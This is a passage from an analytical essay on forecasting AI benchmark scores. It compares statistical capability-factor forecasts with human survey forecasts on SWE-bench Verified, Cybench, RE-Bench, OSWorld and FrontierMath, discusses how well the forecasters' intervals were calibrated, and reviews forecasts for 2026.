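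One method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the simple average in both settings, but the gains were modest and shrank as the new models got stronger. The method starts with a prediction based on earlier models, then corrects it by its average error on the questions the new model has answered. A forecaster can't make this correction for a future model, because that model hasn't answered any questions.

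Reasoning models are a real case of the failure that sceptics expect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model's comparisons of how different AI models had solved easy questions to predict their ability on harder ones. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming no progress since the previous half-year. But comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. In four of ten earlier and later trials in mathematics and science, the method did no better than assuming no progress.

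These results are a serious warning about extrapolation, but the study by Zhang and colleagues uses a baseline that is hard to beat, the new model's average score on randomly chosen questions. If the model's true score is 50%, estimating it from 50 randomly chosen answers gives an average error of only about 5.6 points. A method could fail to improve on this direct measurement and still be far more accurate than anyone expects a year-ahead forecast to be.

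*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* uses one method both to estimate a score from a few questions and to predict one benchmark from others. It treats both tasks as predicting scores from an incomplete collection of earlier answers. This weakens another objection that defenders of factor forecasts might raise, that the two tasks are different. If these methods depend on similar models because of the logic they share, predictions across benchmarks should depend on them too.

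Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that BenchPress works better when the matrix includes recent and closely matching models. In their data, though, errors were lower for high-scoring models than for low-scoring ones, and lower for reasoning models than for others. Frontier models therefore don't seem harder to predict simply because they are at the frontier, provided that similar models are already in the matrix and the new model has some scores of its own.

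How far ahead a forecast looks largely determines whether the matrix will contain models similar to the new one. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, which is between four and five months of progress at their estimated pace. A competitor's model released next month will probably have similar models in the matrix. A model that sets a record a year from now would typically be about 0.55 units above the current best, more than twice the range of the top ten.

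Extrapolation over such a distance doesn't always fail. The curves that Ruan and colleagues published in 2024 stayed accurate for stronger models on four tasks, given those models' results on standard benchmarks. The sceptics' evidence therefore supports wide intervals on year-ahead forecasts more than it supports ignoring the general factor. It counts even more strongly against forecasts that assume the next change in training methods will affect new and old tests equally.

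### Forecasts registered on release day

No published study seems to have tested the assumption directly, by registering forecasts for a random sample of benchmarks on the day of their release and scoring the forecasts a year later. The organisers of such a study could list every new benchmark that meets fixed criteria and draw the sample before anyone knows which ones will become popular. They would also have to commit to running the leading models on every sampled benchmark at the end of the year. Otherwise the results would be missing the benchmarks that everyone ignored, where the two explanations of the correlations differ most.

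Every forecast should start from the same projection of general capability, so that a lucky guess about the pace of AI progress doesn't decide which method wins. At the end of the year, the organisers could replace the projection with the capability that models reached on old tests. The remaining errors would then come from the curve for the new test, from elicitation, or from scores that don't follow the general factor. Running a broader set of models on some of the benchmarks would help separate these causes.

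If one ability underlies all the scores, scores on ignored tests should rise with the general factor about as reliably as scores on popular ones. If there are many abilities, scores should exceed forecasts on popular tests and fall short on ignored ones. Progress can itself make a test popular, so the organisers should measure attention early, for example by recording which developers mention the test in the first three months.

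The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. If the difference between two methods' absolute errors has a standard deviation of 12 points across benchmarks, about 45 benchmarks would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 125. Both figures depend on the benchmarks being independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a new training method could raise scores on many of them in the same year, so several smaller samples from different years would be more useful than one large sample from a single year.

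## How the two kinds of forecast did on the same tests

Around the start of 2025, two groups predicted the highest scores that AI models would reach within a year on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues used the statistical approach they had backtested, while respondents to the AI Digest survey mostly relied on their own judgement. This seems to be the most direct comparison of the two approaches available from published forecasts.

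For these forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues measured capability with the Chatbot Arena rating because almost every leading model had one. The first principal component had done better in their backtest, and the rating explains only 74% of the component's variance. They extended the trend in ratings to January 2026. To convert ratings into scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they fitted the curve to results from 17 models they had tested with simple tools, plus the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they had only eight models' scores from METR, which made the benchmark.

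The survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 345 to 380 people answered each benchmark question. Respondents saw the current records, and some of them extrapolated past progress, so they weren't judging difficulty from the tasks alone. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions to users of its forecasting website, and 8 to 15 people had answered each one by early 2025.

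The table compares the forecasts with the outcomes Epoch AI reports. The errors are in brackets, with a minus sign where the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Factor forecast | Survey median | Metaculus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% (+6) | 88% (+7) | 89.3% (+8) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% (−16) | 62% (−20) | 70.3% (−12) | 82% |
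| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 (−0.40) | 1.1 (−0.03) | 1.25 (+0.12) | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% (−13) | 70.8% (−2) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | none | 40% (−1) | 65.7% (+25) | 40.7% |

### Errors in the same direction

All three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and all three for Cybench were too low. On these two benchmarks, the size and direction of the error depended more on the test than on the method. Averaging a factor forecast with a human one would have helped little, because both were wrong in the same direction. Another human forecast for SWE-bench Verified, from the scenario *AI 2027*, was also too high. It had the score reaching 85% by mid-2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

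The factor forecasts were slightly more accurate than the survey on both tests, but the differences are too small to mean much. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the four points between 66% and 62% are less than two tasks. On SWE-bench Verified the difference is one point, and Pimpale and colleagues give 87% in one part of their paper and 85% in another.

Both forecasts did far better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 26 points on SWE-bench Verified and 47 on Cybench. But adding 30 points to each starting record would have predicted 85% and 65%, with an average miss of about 11 points. That is the same as the average miss for Pimpale and colleagues and smaller than the survey's 14. Although 30 points is an obvious choice only in hindsight, and adding 20 would have raised the average miss to 16, two tests on which such a crude rule does this well can't show that either approach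 adds much.

On RE-Bench, by contrast, the survey did better. Its median was almost exactly right, while the factor forecast was 0.40 too low. Dividing these errors by 1.82, the highest possible average score, makes them roughly comparable with the percentage-point errors on the other two tests. The average error across all three tests is then about 15 points for the factor forecasts and 10 for the survey.

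That reversal isn't a fair test of the method, because the RE-Bench forecast assumed low elicitation, meaning that METR hadn't tried hard to get the best performance out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that 0.73 might be too low for that reason. The outcome is also uncertain, because the score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

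RE-Bench is the closest that Pimpale and colleagues came to forecasting a new benchmark. It came out in November 2024, a few months after the other two, and they had the fewest scores for it. Their central estimate was that models would reach a score of 1, the level of METR's reference solutions, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but the interval spanned almost eight years, so nearly any outcome would have been.

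The comparison also slightly favours the survey, because its figures are medians of several hundred answers, while the other forecasts come from a single statistical model. Individual errors partly cancel in a median. Many respondents had more recent information too, because they answered after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Pimpale and colleagues said their approach might be too conservative because it made no allowance for reasoning models. It was too conservative on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified.

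### An outdated record for Cybench

The survey's largest miss was partly due to a mistake in its background material. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. Respondents therefore expected a rise of 27 points from a baseline that was ten points too low. If they had expected the same rise from 45%, their median would have been 72%, or 71% if the rise is measured in logits. The correct baseline could therefore have about halved the 20-point miss.

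The rest may come from respondents' arguments about difficulty and company secrecy, or from chance. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, explains in Planned Obsolescence that the 82% comes from Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up. If a model's true success rate were 82%, its score on so few tasks would have a standard error of about six points.

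Pimpale and colleagues probably went wrong on Cybench for a different reason. They forecast 55% for simple setups and 66% for the best public ones, a gap of only 11 points, compared with 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. They thought the Cybench gap was small because testers had so far put much less effort into that benchmark. If so, their forecast for the best setups reflected that low effort, and later testers who tried harder would beat it.

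### FrontierMath before and after o3

FrontierMath was the survey's closest case to a cold start, since the benchmark was only a few weeks old when the survey opened. The best score at launch was 2%. The median human forecast was 40%, less than a percentage point from the outcome.

It was mostly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The earlier median was therefore about 10% and the later one about 50%. Epoch AI writes "30%" rather than 30 points, but it must mean points, because Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's score, which they put at 24%, had already passed the earlier median.

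The overall median fell between the two because some people answered before the announcement and others after it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it. If everyone had answered in early December, the survey would have been off by about 30 points, only nine points closer than a forecast that the record would stay at 2%. The announcement also affected the final ranking. One member of the AI Futures Project's staff ranked 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before it.

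The 10-point overestimate in the later group may largely reflect the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's measurements of o3. These respondents started from OpenAI's figure of 24%, but their forecasts were judged against Epoch AI's measurements, in which o3 scored only 18.7%. The logits of these two scores differ by 0.32. Lowering the logit of a 50% forecast by the same amount gives 42%, close to the actual 40.7%. So the later group may have predicted later progress very well and been wrong mainly about the starting score.

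Forecasters on Metaculus overreacted more. Their estimate of the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 fell from 65.7% early that year to 42.4% once 22 people had taken part (Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*). New information didn't always make their estimates more accurate. Their RE-Bench estimate went from 1.25 to 0.933, which was further from the outcome of 1.13 (Metaculus, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, 2024).

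Nobody seems to have published a factor forecast for FrontierMath at its launch, but the curve from an earlier section, which goes through the 1% and 2% scores of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allows a rough reconstruction. The highest value on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2025 was 154, and the curve gives 46% for a model at that level. This would have been a good forecast, but nobody could have known in advance that the index would reach 154. Epoch AI's trend for models that don't reason, extended to the end of 2025, gives an index value of about 140, for which the curve predicts only 6%.

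The reconstruction shows how much depended on the capability projection, but the launch scores are too low and rounded to show that the curve works. A factor forecast based on the old trend would have missed by about 35 points, and the people who answered before o3 missed by about 30. Both errors come largely from not anticipating how much reasoning models would improve. Cotra, who registered her predictions a week before the announcement, overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath.

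### How often the intervals held the outcome

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. About 557 of these 684 intervals, or 81%, contained the outcome. The share was 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified, 86.6% for RE-Bench, 85.8% for OSWorld, 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70.0% for Cybench.

That is remarkably close to 80%, given that people are usually overconfident when they give such ranges. But the 684 intervals concern only five outcomes, and if one record had been 15 points higher, many of the intervals would have missed it. Fewer than half of those who answered each benchmark question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The FrontierMath figure also combines people who answered before and after o3. Someone who gave an interval of 5% to 20% in early December was wrong by a wide margin, and the combined share doesn't show how common this was.

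The OSWorld share may be too high. Epoch AI first reported a record score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, but the more detailed part of its analysis still uses the old figure. If Epoch AI also used the old figure to calculate the share, the true share is probably lower, because the corrected score is about 13 points from the median forecast of 60%, rather than about 6.

OSWorld also changed while people were forecasting scores on it. In July 2025 its makers revised most of the tasks, and they later changed the instructions for another tenth of them. About a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. Respondents had based their forecasts on a version where the best score was 24.5% and computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks. The record at the end of the year was almost the same as the students' score but came from a substantially different set of tasks, so Costa's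 doubt about changing measures applies here.

### The 2022 tournament

Human forecasters look less accurate in an older contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Their forecasts included scores on MMLU, MATH (a set of competition problems) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). They also predicted when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

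| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely outcome doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but the participants gave low probabilities to all four outcomes, and each time AI had progressed faster than they expected. The four results aren't independent, because faster general progress raises all of them. The errors therefore amount to one large mistake about the pace of AI, and reading the test questions more closely probably wouldn't have prevented it.

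The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Over all 38 questions that had outcomes, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Their failure to beat the no-change rule is less worrying for benchmark forecasts, because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change works well for those but badly for AI benchmarks. The trend result is more worrying, because the institute found no evidence that even the median of the participants' forecasts beat the trend, although taking the median greatly improved accuracy.

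The survey medians came much closer in 2025, but this may be because the respondents were a very different group, not because people had learned to forecast AI. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines that could outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will look skilled in a year of fast progress, even if it has no special insight into the tests. Some evidence goes against this explanation, because respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, and may have been slightly less accurate.

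### Forecasts for 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of factor forecasts and difficulty judgements on truly new benchmarks. The 2026 edition of the survey might allow another comparison on established ones. It closed on 25 January 2026, but its questions run to the end of the year and no interim standings seem to be public. Other forecasts for 2026 are already informative because events have overtaken many of them.

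In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark on which scores were close to zero. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert expected.

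A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. When the survey began, the top four models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five (33%). A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the record at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. Fitting a curve would also have been difficult, because four leading models with one correct answer each give no information about the slope. A statistical forecaster would have had to estimate the slope from other tests.

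Todd, who was on the panel, predicted in August 2025 that the FrontierMath record would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The record reached 40% within five months and 94% by September 2026. He thinks he went wrong partly by reasoning in percentage points. He now says that, on the curve benchmarks tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In logits, those two steps are similar in size, at 0.71 and 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Factor forecasts that use a logistic curve avoid this mistake automatically.

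The few people who bet in the prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* in late 2024 gave about a 20% chance that a model would reach 80% by the end of 2026. One outcome is weak evidence of whether 20% was reasonable, but the estimate was at least a warning that very fast progress was possible on a test where the best models had scored 2%.

Even short-range forecasts have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of 2026. The median predictions were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest measured time horizon was 1.5 hours. Todd says that models reached three hours that month.

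Cotra's forecast for FrontierMath is the best recent example of a person using a capability factor. In January 2026 she predicted that the highest value on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, slightly below its recent pace. Epoch AI's curve gives a FrontierMath score of about 85% at 169, which she lowered to about 80% because progress might slow near the top. For the hardest tier, and for any other benchmark in the index with plenty of room to improve, she used the curve's score unchanged.

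Her 80% was much closer to the later record of 94% than Todd's 32%, but the comparison is unfair to him because she made her forecast five months later, when the record had already passed 32%. FrontierMath was also no longer new, and the curve she used drew on many scores. Her example does show how a forecaster can get from a record of about 40% to a forecast of 80% without special insight into the problems. Few of the panel's experts seem to have thought a score that high was plausible for the end of 2026.

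Her forecast of the index has been close so far. A steady rise from 154 to 169 would have reached about 164 by 1 September 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for the best model on that date was 162.5, although refitting makes older and newer index values slightly inconsistent. The conversion into a FrontierMath score was less accurate. If the curve passed through the record of 41% at an index value of 154 and through 85% at 169, it would give about 69% for a model at 162.5, but the actual record in September was 94%.

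Corrections to FrontierMath probably account for more than half of that 25-point gap. Errors in the original problems would have made a score of 94% practically impossible, so the new record presumably comes from the corrected version. If a third of the original problems were unsolvable, 41% on the old version corresponds to about 61% on the new one. A forecast that starts from 61% with the same slope gives 84% for September, ten points below the record.

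Cotra's other forecasts were also low. She expected the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought this looked too conservative. In August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that models were reaching her practical milestones, such as playing a video game or solving the hardest Olympiad problem, 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while organising events and making videos were roughly on schedule. The index rose almost exactly as she had forecast during the same months, so most of her errors came from predicting results on particular tasks from general capability.
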